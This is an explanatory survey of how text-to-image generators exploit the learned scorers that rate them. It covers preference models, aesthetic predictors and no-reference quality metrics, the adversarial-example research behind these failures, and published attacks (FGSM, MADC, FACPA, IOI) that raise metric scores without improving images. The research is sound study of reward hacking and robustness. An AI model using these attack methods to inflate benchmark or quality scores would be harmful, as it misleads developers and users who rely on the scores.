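# How image generators fool the learned models that score them

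## How generated images are scored

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers need to know which pictures the public will like far more often than they can ask people. So they train a second model, the scorer, which takes an image, often together with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict human judgement. Developers first used these scores to compare generators and to pick the best of several pictures. Many now also train the generator to produce images that score higher.

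Training a generator to raise its score can make its pictures visibly worse. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly released generator from Black Forest Labs, to score higher on HPSv2, a scorer that predicts which pictures people prefer. The score kept rising, but the colours grew stronger until the pictures became severely over-saturated at around the 160th training step. When the team used another scorer, UnifiedReward, the score also rose, but the pictures became unnaturally dark.

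### From noise to a picture, and from a picture to numbers

Most image generators of this kind are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn by damaging pictures and repairing them. In the flow version, the developer takes a training picture x₀ (usually in compressed form) and an equally large array of random numbers x₁, and blends the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the blend is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the program draws fresh noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction, running the network again at each step. Wang and colleagues used 30 steps. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model as likewise starting from random noise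 and removing a little at a time. A different draw of noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a developer can always produce more candidates to score.

Scorers work best on finished pictures. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested their scorer on unfinished pictures from a 40-step generator. Every picture scored low up to about step 15, and the scores didn't separate good results from bad ones until about step 30.

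Many scorers work from an embedding of the image rather than its pixels. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a trained network computes from the image. The best-known embeddings come from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings, and mismatched pictures and captions dissimilar ones. Two photographs of a red barn therefore get similar embeddings even if almost none of their pixels match.

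CLIP's embeddings contain a surprising amount of information about how good a picture is, although CLIP wasn't trained to judge quality. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tested one CLIP model on AVA, a large collection of images that people rated for beauty from 1 to 10. Ranking the images along a single direction in the model's embedding space gave an order that correlated at 0.71 with the average human ratings (1 would be a perfect match), about the same as the 0.70 from a network fine-tuned for the purpose. On KonIQ-10k, a collection rated for technical quality, the single direction did worse than fine-tuning, at 0.79 compared with 0.89. A scorer that uses CLIP embeddings in a simple way probably misses some of the visual damage that people notice.

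### The families of scorer

An aesthetic predictor takes only an image and returns a predicted beauty rating. It doesn't receive the prompt, so a picture of a sunset gets the same rating whether the user asked for a sunset or a portrait. The standard one is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann built for LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Schuhmann put a small network on top of the CLIP embedding and trained it on three sets of ratings from 1 to 10: AVA, a set of AI-generated images and a set of logos. He chose this design over others because it "worked best just from visual inspection". LAION had released no successor as of January 2026, but others have built newer predictors on larger models. *AesRM* (2026) describes one called ArtiMuse, which uses a vision-language model and averages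 the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

No-reference quality metrics also take only the image, but they measure visual quality, including sharpness, noise and compression damage. They are called "no-reference" because they have no undamaged original to compare the image with. Developers train them on human ratings like those in KonIQ-10k. MANIQA and DeQA are two such metrics used in work on image generators.

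Prompt-match scores measure whether the picture shows what the user requested. CLIPScore measures how close the CLIP embedding of the picture is to that of the prompt. It needs no human ratings, only the captions CLIP was trained on. For a more literal check, the developer runs an object detector such as Grounding DINO on the picture and gives credit if it finds the things the prompt names.

Vision-language judges are language models that also read images. The developer gives the judge the picture, the prompt and a question. The score is either a grade that the judge writes out or the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several such judges, including VQAScore and UnifiedReward, the model discussed above in connection with the dark pictures. The wording of the question can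 change the score considerably, as a later section explains.

Most of the rewards in this literature come from the remaining family, preference models. A preference model scores an image given its prompt. It is trained on choices made by people who looked at two or more images generated from the same prompt and picked the one they liked best.

### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two pictures is not a number, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all preference models use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical device for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that each picture has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

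P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 0.5 higher, the formula predicts that people will choose A 62% of the time, and if A scores 2 higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the pictures people chose. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. When A scores 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.47 if the person chose A and 0.97 if the person chose B.

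The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores changes no prediction. A preference score therefore means little on its own. Released scorers also use their own units (HPSv2 values tend to lie near 0.3), so the 62% rule applies only after the reader undoes the scaling. Images from one prompt often get nearly identical scores, as *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) illustrates for CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1, a version of HPSv2. Some training methods magnify these tiny differences.

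An early version appears in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the system behind DALL-E 2. The researchers fitted a linear scorer on CLIP embeddings to 15,000 comparisons left over from their own human evaluations, and used it to choose settings before asking people again. Later models use the same formula on a larger scale. The table draws on Xu and colleagues; Ma, Shui and colleagues' *HPSv3* (2025); *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026); and Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett's *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026).

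| Scorer | Starting network | Human comparisons | What the raters had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP, an image-and-text network | 137,000 | Prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | about 500,000 | "Click the image you personally prefer" |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,000 | A mix of personal taste, prompt match and image quality |
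| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million | Aesthetics, prompt match and overall coherence |

Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 6,399 comparisons from prompts kept out of training. It gave the preferred picture the higher score 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor, 54.8% for CLIPScore and 50% for random guessing. No scorer can agree with everyone, because people differ about pictures. Two of the annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, which is close to ImageReward's accuracy.

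Ma and colleagues tried to get cleaner data for HPSv3. They had 9 to 19 annotators compare each pair of images, trained only on pairs where the annotators overwhelmingly agreed, and had the model output a spread along with each score. They also added 57,759 photographs from the web so that the data would include pictures better than generated ones. They selected these photographs by running an aesthetic predictor and keeping the top tenth in each category, so another learned scorer helped determine HPSv3's training data.

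### What the training leaves open

The Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on pictures that somebody compared, so a network can give any score to other kinds of picture without raising the penalty. The network may well generalise sensibly to them, but the training does not require it to.

The rated pictures are also less varied than the size of the datasets suggests. According to Ma and colleagues, the earlier preference models learned mainly from the output of Stable Diffusion and its variants. Mannering and colleagues treat real photographs as outside the training distribution of most preference models except HPSv3. A generator in training can produce pictures unlike any that the raters judged, and the next section explains why scorers fail on them.

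A scorer's output becomes a *reward* when someone uses it to select, steer or train a generator. The *true preference* is how people would judge the image if asked, which the scorer only approximates. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the true preference, or that harm it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) applies a stricter test to images, requiring that the scores increase while people judge the pictures to be worse.

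*Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise the reward after the true preference has stopped improving or has begun to fall. In the FLUX.1-dev run, it had started by step 160 at the latest, and probably earlier, since a picture can be too colourful well before it collapses. The exact point is hard to identify without asking people to judge the images at regular intervals, which few training runs do.

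### Invisible changes and visible habits

A high score can be wrong in two quite different ways.

An image's score can jump without the image looking any better to people. This can happen when many pixel values shift by amounts too small to see, or when the change is visible but looks like grain or static. An input that an optimiser has built so that a model's output is badly wrong is called an *adversarial example*. The whole gain in score is spurious, because people see the same picture as before or the same picture with added noise.

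In other cases the picture changes visibly, towards something the scorer overvalues, such as saturated colour, gloss or clutter. Part of the gain may be real at first, since raters often like a bit more colour. But the score keeps rising as colour is added beyond the point where people want more.

These tendencies differ from scorer to scorer. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) compares inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture, after training them on image pairs ranked by different scorers. With HPSv2, one of the models produced overly bright light, too much detail and unnaturally vivid colour. PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Both scorers learned from human choices but favour opposite qualities, so at least one of them must be exaggerating something that people do not generally want.

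A scoring model's bias can begin with its human raters, as a study of faces suggests. Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs, used an editing model to vary 40 attributes one at a time, and scored the 16,000 results with five preference models. For four of the models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did, at 0.49 to 0.68. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose raters were least encouraged to follow their own taste. Mannering and colleagues then asked 47 people to rank faces. Participants tended to rank more attractive faces higher, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality, and even when both photographs were real.

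A preference model that gives pretty faces higher scores is, in a sense, working as intended, since raters do choose them. But its scores mislead a developer who wants to know which generator makes better images. In one example, all four scorers shown rated a visibly flawed image of an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5 (2022) above an image of an unattractive face from GPT-Image-2 (2026), even though GPT-Image-2 had drawn what the prompt requested.

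A scorer can also give too little weight to flaws that people notice immediately. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair from one prompt, with one sound image and one that had a structural fault such as a distorted object. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42% and the quality metric MANIQA in 39%. ImageReward was the best of the existing scorers at 68%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, as one might expect, because it can still recognize a bent tennis racket as a tennis racket. A generator that trains on such scores gets little or no penalty for structural faults.

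The obvious check is a *held-out scorer*, one that plays no part in the optimisation, but it can miss problems if it shares biases with the scorer used in training. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that one inpainting model trained on HPSv2's rankings did fairly well on other public scorers but poorly when GPT-4 judged the results, and suggests that HPSv2 and many other scorers may share biases. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After training on HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev scored slightly higher than before on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, none of which were used in the training, but fell from 61.3% to 58.8% on a separate test of whether the pictures matched the details of their prompts.

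## Why learned scorers can be fooled

Researchers first saw this problem in classifiers, networks that sort pictures into named categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used an optimiser to look for small changes that would make the label wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the optimiser found changes that were too small for people to see but could make the network label a lion "library".

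A classifier computes a number for every category and reports the category with the highest, so an attack fools it only by making a wrong category's number the highest. A scorer computes a single number, so an attack has no threshold to cross. Even a tiny increase in the score can decide which of several similar pictures a developer keeps.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks fail because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Earlier explanations had instead blamed overfitting, or the highly curved functions that deep networks compute.

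Take the simplest possible scorer, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε, which amounts to adding ε·sign(w). Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

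ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·n·m

where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 150,528. Let the values run from 0 to 1, let m be 0.001, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. If this were a preference model's score, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that 64% of people prefer the altered picture to the original, although nobody can tell the two apart.

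A random change of the same size barely affects the score. If each value goes up or down at random with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is ε·√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). With weights of equal size, this is about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than the aligned change. A scorer can therefore be stable under random noise but still be fooled by a deliberately chosen change, so random noise is a poor test of whether a scorer is safe to optimise. The gap widens in larger images, because the aligned change grows in proportion to n and the random change only in proportion to √n.

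Close to any particular picture, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each pixel value, takes the place of the weights w. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from a 1.6% error rate to 99%. A deeper network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These digit experiments used a large ε of 0.25, which makes a visible change but leaves the digits easy for people to read. For a network trained on photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label of the example picture in their paper.

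The linear account has gaps for deep networks. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so an estimate from one step gets worse as the step gets longer (later attacks recompute the gradient after every small move). As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a deep network could in principle stay flat around every training picture and still separate the categories. The linear account takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training leaves the network with so many small sensitivities.

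Learned scorers may be fooled partly because a model can test well without having learned the correct function. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but most axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so it misclassified some points on the spheres. A scorer can likewise have high average accuracy on held-out comparisons and still make some errors, which an optimiser searches for.

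### Searching far from any real picture

An attacker who keeps ε small produces an image close to a real picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped that limit and searched for any image that a classifier would label with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly alters a population of images and keeps an altered image if it scores higher for some category than any image before it.

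"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used an evolutionary algorithm to create images that classifiers would label with high confidence, and tested two ways of building them. The first altered pixels individually and produced static. In fewer than 50 rounds, a digit classifier labelled this static as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static, which reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 categories after 20,000 rounds. The second method used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, producing stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. After 5,000 rounds, the ImageNet classifier's median confidence in these patterns was 88%, about the same as for real photographs, though people could not recognise most of them.

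The patterns shared features with the objects they were mistaken for. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white ground, and the "starfish" had a starfish's orange and the blue of water. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated motif, the confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. Something similar seems to happen when a generator trained on HPSv2 makes its colours ever stronger. A cue that predicts the right answer in moderate amounts keeps raising the score even in amounts that no training picture contained.

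An invisible perturbation shows that a network's output changes too fast around real pictures, whereas a fooling image lies where the network had no training pictures and has to extrapolate. A classifier has to divide the whole space of possible images among its categories, including the enormous regions that contain no recognisable picture. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model's outputs become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. When they fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases. Training likewise leaves a preference model's scores unconstrained on pictures unlike any that people compared.

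A generator trained on a score falls somewhere between these cases. It starts with plausible pictures, but no perturbation budget keeps its outputs close to them. Its fooling images probably won't look like static either. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the geometric look of Nguyen's patterns to the search method. By that reasoning, a generator that mostly draws plausible pictures should find high-scoring images that still look like pictures but are glossier or more crowded than people want.

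Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training set under a separate label. After 15 rounds of retraining the digit classifier, evolution still produced new images that scored 99.99%. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also applied the "fooling image" label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of pattern network. It had learned to detect the style of images this kind of network produces, so a search using a different image generator might well still fool it.

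### Cues that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known explanation of why networks have so many small sensitivities. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that these sensitivities help networks classify images. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category, and training does not teach a network to ignore the patterns people can't see.

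Their definitions make this precise for two categories, with y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the perturbation budget:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

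A *non-robust feature* helps a model judge ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse what it indicates with a change that nobody sees.

To test whether such features exist, the team built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they took a picture of a cat, added a tiny perturbation that made a trained classifier call it a dog, and labelled it "dog". They did this throughout CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, giving every picture in a category the same wrong label. Then they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The features a person could see in the training set would have led the network to the wrong answers, so it must have learned about real dogs from the perturbations.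 When the team picked the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%.

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical respondents independently reproduced the experiment. One of them, Gabriel Goh, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary visible features. He was partly right about the version with random labels, where *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such traces. He found no sign of them in the version with fixed wrong labels, which is the stronger evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should count as useful features at all.

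The other sceptic, Nakkiran (2019), accepted that non-robust features exist but denied that they explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, a task with no subtle cues, after giving 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped almost every answer.

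Both explanations are plausible for preference models. Suppose one generator wins most of the comparisons in a dataset, and its pictures have a faint texture from the way it converts compressed data into pixels. A preference model that rewards the texture will predict the human choices better, even though no rater noticed it. Nakkiran's result is worrying because preference data contains far more disagreement than his 10%. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other only about two thirds of the time, and a network trained long enough to fit all their choices may become fragile in the same way.

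Two more respondents, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, saw non-robust features as one example of a wider problem, that models rely on superficial correlations. Their view also covers cues that people can see, such as the strong colour and pretty faces that many scorers reward.

### When two models make the same mistake

An image that fools one network often fools others, even those with a different design or different training pictures (Szegedy et al., 2013). If errors transfer between scorers in this way, checking one scorer with a held-out scorer may confirm a gain that people would not see.

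Goodfellow and colleagues thought that different networks end up close to the same linear function because they learn the same task. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and ran a simple linear model on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to shared non-robust features. They trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

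How often an image that fools one network also fools another depends on how the attacker searches for it. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) kept perturbations as small as possible and found relatively little transfer between ImageNet networks. About 64% of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for one network got the same label from a second network of the same design, but only about 20% did when the designs differed.

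Nakkiran showed that an attacker can make pictures that fool one network but almost never fool others. At each step, he changed the picture to push the target network towards the wrong answer and ten other networks towards the right one. The attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the resulting pictures fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

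If an image generator's held-out score stays flat while its reward climbs, the optimiser may have found something peculiar to the training scorer, as Nakkiran did on purpose. Developers who check only that the held-out score hasn't fallen will miss this.

Averaging several models gives only limited protection, because an attacker can optimise against the average. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the average of a set of twelve digit classifiers and still produced a 91.1% error rate. Nguyen and colleagues averaged three ImageNet classifiers of different designs, and an evolutionary search still found patterns that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

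### Training against the attack

*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done the worst that the budget ρ allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The standard training method comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. For each training picture, the program takes several gradient steps that increase the error, bringing the picture back within the budget after each step if necessary. It then updates the network on the altered picture with the original label, and the next attack targets the updated network. For the linear scorer, the strongest attack within the budget can be calculated exactly. It gains ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which was 0.59 in the earlier example, so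 training removes small weights that add more risk than accuracy.

An early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81.4%. Making a network more robust can also lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it stops using some cues that predict the right answer.

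An ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise to a person, but adversarial training tends to make the gradient follow recognisable shapes and parts. This side effect matters a great deal for image generation. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this effect for a simple model with two categories. In that model, adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line joining the two category averages, so that following the gradient makes a typical member of one category more like a typical member of the other.

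Large changes that fool a robust network can also change what people see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes attacks on Madry's robust digit classifier that erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo did the same with photographs, using changes of size 30 on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by 130. The changes altered both the classifier's answers and those of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size did not affect people's answers.

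In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to make pictures without a generator. They changed the pixels step by step to raise the score for a category, and recognisable pictures of it emerged. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier done much the same with an ordinary classifier and produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. The two searches were nearly the same, so the difference in results comes mainly from the classifier. Robust classifiers are also better at steering diffusion models, a technique explained in a later section.

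Adversarial training has limits as a defence for scorers. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking in image generators as a form of adversarial attack, but they consider a fully robust preference model impractical because it would need a larger network and more labelled data. Madry's adversarially trained networks remained open to attacks that work without gradients. Adversarial training also protects only against changes within a set distance of the original picture. It assumes that every picture within that distance deserves the original's label, which is reasonable for invisible changes. But a generator in training can move much further, so a scorer that ignores every invisible change can still give too much credit for saturated colour.

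## Raising a quality metric without improving the image

Anyone with a copy of a scorer can raise a finished picture's score directly, by letting an optimiser adjust the pixels. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and f the metric, the attack solves this problem:

maximise f(x′) subject to dist(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here dist measures how different the two pictures are, often as the largest change to any pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest difference allowed. Much of the research on such perturbations concerns no-reference quality metrics, which are easy to fool because they receive only x′, the altered picture. An older formula such as PSNR compares x′ with the original pixel by pixel, so any change lowers the score.

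### From slow attacks to fast ones

The most direct attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps of size α:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α·sign(∇f(x_t)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within the budget. The attack is strong, but it is slow because the program must compute a new gradient for every step. It also tends to leave speckle in smooth areas such as clear sky, where people notice it most.

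Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, describe two refinements that make the changes harder to see. Jari Korhonen and Junyong You multiply the gradient by a map of the picture's edges, which concentrates the changes in textured regions. An attack called MADC holds the mean squared difference from the original fixed. If g₁ is the gradient of the score and g₂ the gradient of the squared difference, MADC moves the picture along

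g₁ − (g₂·g₁ / g₂·g₂)·g₂

Each step follows the score's gradient, without the part that would change the squared difference. Small corrections after each step then bring the squared difference back to its fixed value.

An attacker with many pictures to process can compute a universal perturbation in advance, which is a single pattern that raises the score of nearly any picture. The attacker can average the one-step perturbations of many training pictures, or optimise the pattern itself on batches of pictures. After that, attacking a new picture only requires adding the pattern to it. Because the pattern isn't tailored to each picture, it raises the score less than a perturbation computed for that picture could.

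Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2023), in *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image Quality Metrics*, trained a small network to choose the perturbation for each picture. Their attack, FACPA, looks for the function p that gives the largest average gain over N training pictures:

maximise over p: (1/N)·Σ [ f(xᵢ + p(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ) ], with no pixel value changing by more than 10/255

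A separate network was trained against each metric on 10,000 ordinary photographs, then tested on new pictures. The table compares the gains with those of three earlier attacks, including an iterative one by Weixia Zhang and colleagues that uses a second metric to limit visible damage.

| Attack | Gain on Linearity | Gain on VSFA | Gain on MDTVSFA | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and You, 10 steps | 21.0% | 41.7% | 39.3% | 1.0 to 4.8 seconds |
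| Zhang and colleagues, 10 steps | 26.1% | 30.9% | 47.9% | 1.6 to 6.0 seconds |
| Universal perturbation | 22.9% | 22.0% | 29.4% | 0.011 seconds |
| FACPA | 32.0% | 30.6% | 40.3% | 0.015 seconds |

FACPA had the largest gain on one of the three metrics. An iterative attack did better on the other two but took hundreds of times as long. The comparison doesn't measure how visible each attack's changes were, and FACPA's were easy to see.

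That result comes from a later paper by the same team. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, designed an attack that needs only one gradient step per video frame. (IOI stands for "invisible one-iteration".) It first applies the fast gradient sign method to the frame. It then breaks both versions of the frame into wave patterns with a Fourier transform, and keeps the strongest patterns, which carry the main content, from the original. Only the remaining fine detail comes from the altered version. Finally, it computes a weight w between 0 and 1 for each pixel from how much the picture varies nearby, and blends the two sets of detail:

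final frame = original main content + w·altered detail + (1 − w)·original detail

The value of w is zero in smooth areas, so the frame doesn't change there. It is larger in foliage or gravel, where the altered detail is hard to tell from real texture.

To compare the attacks fairly, the team gave each one step and increased its strength until it raised the metric's score as much as IOI did (15.3% on average), or until the score stopped rising. They attacked PaQ-2-PiQ, a no-reference metric, on 12 three-second videos, and asked people which video in a pair looked better. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn 8,220 answers from 685 people into a preference score for each attack. IOI scored 2.97, the best earlier attack 2.16, FACPA 0.87 and the universal perturbation 0.19. If these scores are on a natural-log scale, people would choose IOI's video over the best rival's about 69% of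 the time. The scores only compare the attacks with each other, so they show that IOI does less visible damage than its rivals, but people may still be able to see it.

IOI's advantage depends on the attack having to be fast. When Shumitskaya and colleagues allowed 20 steps, most of the slower attacks looked about as good. For video, though, one step on every frame works better than ten steps on every tenth frame. Both take the same time, but a video's score is an average over its frames, so leaving most frames unchanged gives up most of the possible gain. IOI processed about eight frames a second on a modest graphics card. Compressing the attacked videos only reduced the gain from 14.6% to 12.2%, but resizing the frames reduced it to about 1%.

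IOI's main limitation is that the attacker needs the metric's weights. Its perturbations transferred poorly to other metrics, and attacks that work without the weights were much slower. But an attacker can often get the weights, because organisers of public benchmarks usually publish the metrics they use.

### Which metrics resist

Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine attacks on 15 no-reference metrics: three kinds of universal perturbation, four versions of the gradient sign method, MADC, and Korhonen and You's attack. They tested the released metrics, without retraining them, on three collections of images and video.

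Raw scores from different metrics are not comparable, so the team rescaled each metric so its scores on untouched pictures ran from 0 to 1. They also stretched the scales to give all the metrics a similar spread of scores. A gain of 0.1 therefore means an attack raised the score by a tenth of the metric's normal range.

Every metric was vulnerable, though to very different degrees. The next table gives results for eight of them. The last column shows how far repeated gradient steps moved the whole distribution of scores, with larger numbers meaning a larger upward shift.

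| Metric | Average gain over all nine attacks | Shift under repeated gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.203 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 1.063 |
| META-IQA | 0.241 | 1.307 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.836 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 1.011 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 2.054 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 3.344 |

FPR estimates the features a network would extract from an undamaged version of a picture, then compares them with the features of the picture itself. It did worst on every overall measure. Attacks raised its scores by an average of more than two and a half times their normal range, so attacked pictures scored far above any real picture in the test.

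Antsiferova and colleagues name MANIQA, META-IQA, NIMA, RANK-IQA and MDTVSFA as the metrics that resisted best. MANIQA resisted universal perturbations so well that some of them lowered its score, which improves its average, but it came twelfth of the 15 under repeated gradient steps. CLIP-IQA did best under repeated gradient steps, and those results are more relevant to someone who wants to optimise pictures against a metric's gradient.

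The team looked for design features that the resistant metrics share. Many of them crop or resize the picture before scoring it, which probably disrupts a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. META-IQA does neither, but it uses a fairly small network already trained on many kinds of distortion.

The benchmark has an online leaderboard that accepts new metrics. Three of the same researchers were more pessimistic a year later in the *IOI* paper, writing that nobody had yet proposed a robust no-reference metric because the known defences make metrics less accurate.

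### Aesthetic predictors and visible damage

Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in models that predict beauty. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a network on AVA to predict how many people would give a photograph each rating from 1 to 10. To see what the network relied on, they set a slightly better or worse set of ratings as the target for each picture and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the prediction moved towards it.

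Scores were much easier to lower than to raise, but the attacks could still raise the predicted average rating of most pictures by a point or more. The changes to the pictures were invisible in both cases. A point is a lot on this scale, since the network's typical error was only about half a point. A simple weighted sum would move equally far in either direction under the same limit on changes to the picture, so these attacks must have gone beyond the region where the network behaves like one.

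Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, reported a different weakness, in NIMA, an aesthetic predictor also trained on AVA. Their privacy task was to alter photographs so that a scene classifier could no longer recognise the place, without making the photographs less attractive, and they used NIMA to measure attractiveness. To test NIMA, they added heavy visible noise to 100 pictures with a single large gradient sign step of 0.15. The average NIMA score fell only from 4.26 to 3.98.

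Linardos and colleagues describe this as low sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. They had aimed the perturbation at the scene classifier, so the test doesn't show how robust NIMA is to a direct attack. It does show that NIMA's score barely changes with damage that would ruin a photograph for most people. The researchers suggest that the training data is responsible. AVA comes from a website for photography enthusiasts, so a network can learn a lot from it about composition but little about noise, which almost none of the photographs contain.

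Write h(x) for the true preference. The two weaknesses are then:

- Sensitivity to invisible change: h(x′) is about the same as h(x), but f(x′) is much higher than f(x).
- Insensitivity to visible damage: h(x′) is much lower than h(x), but f(x′) is about the same as f(x).

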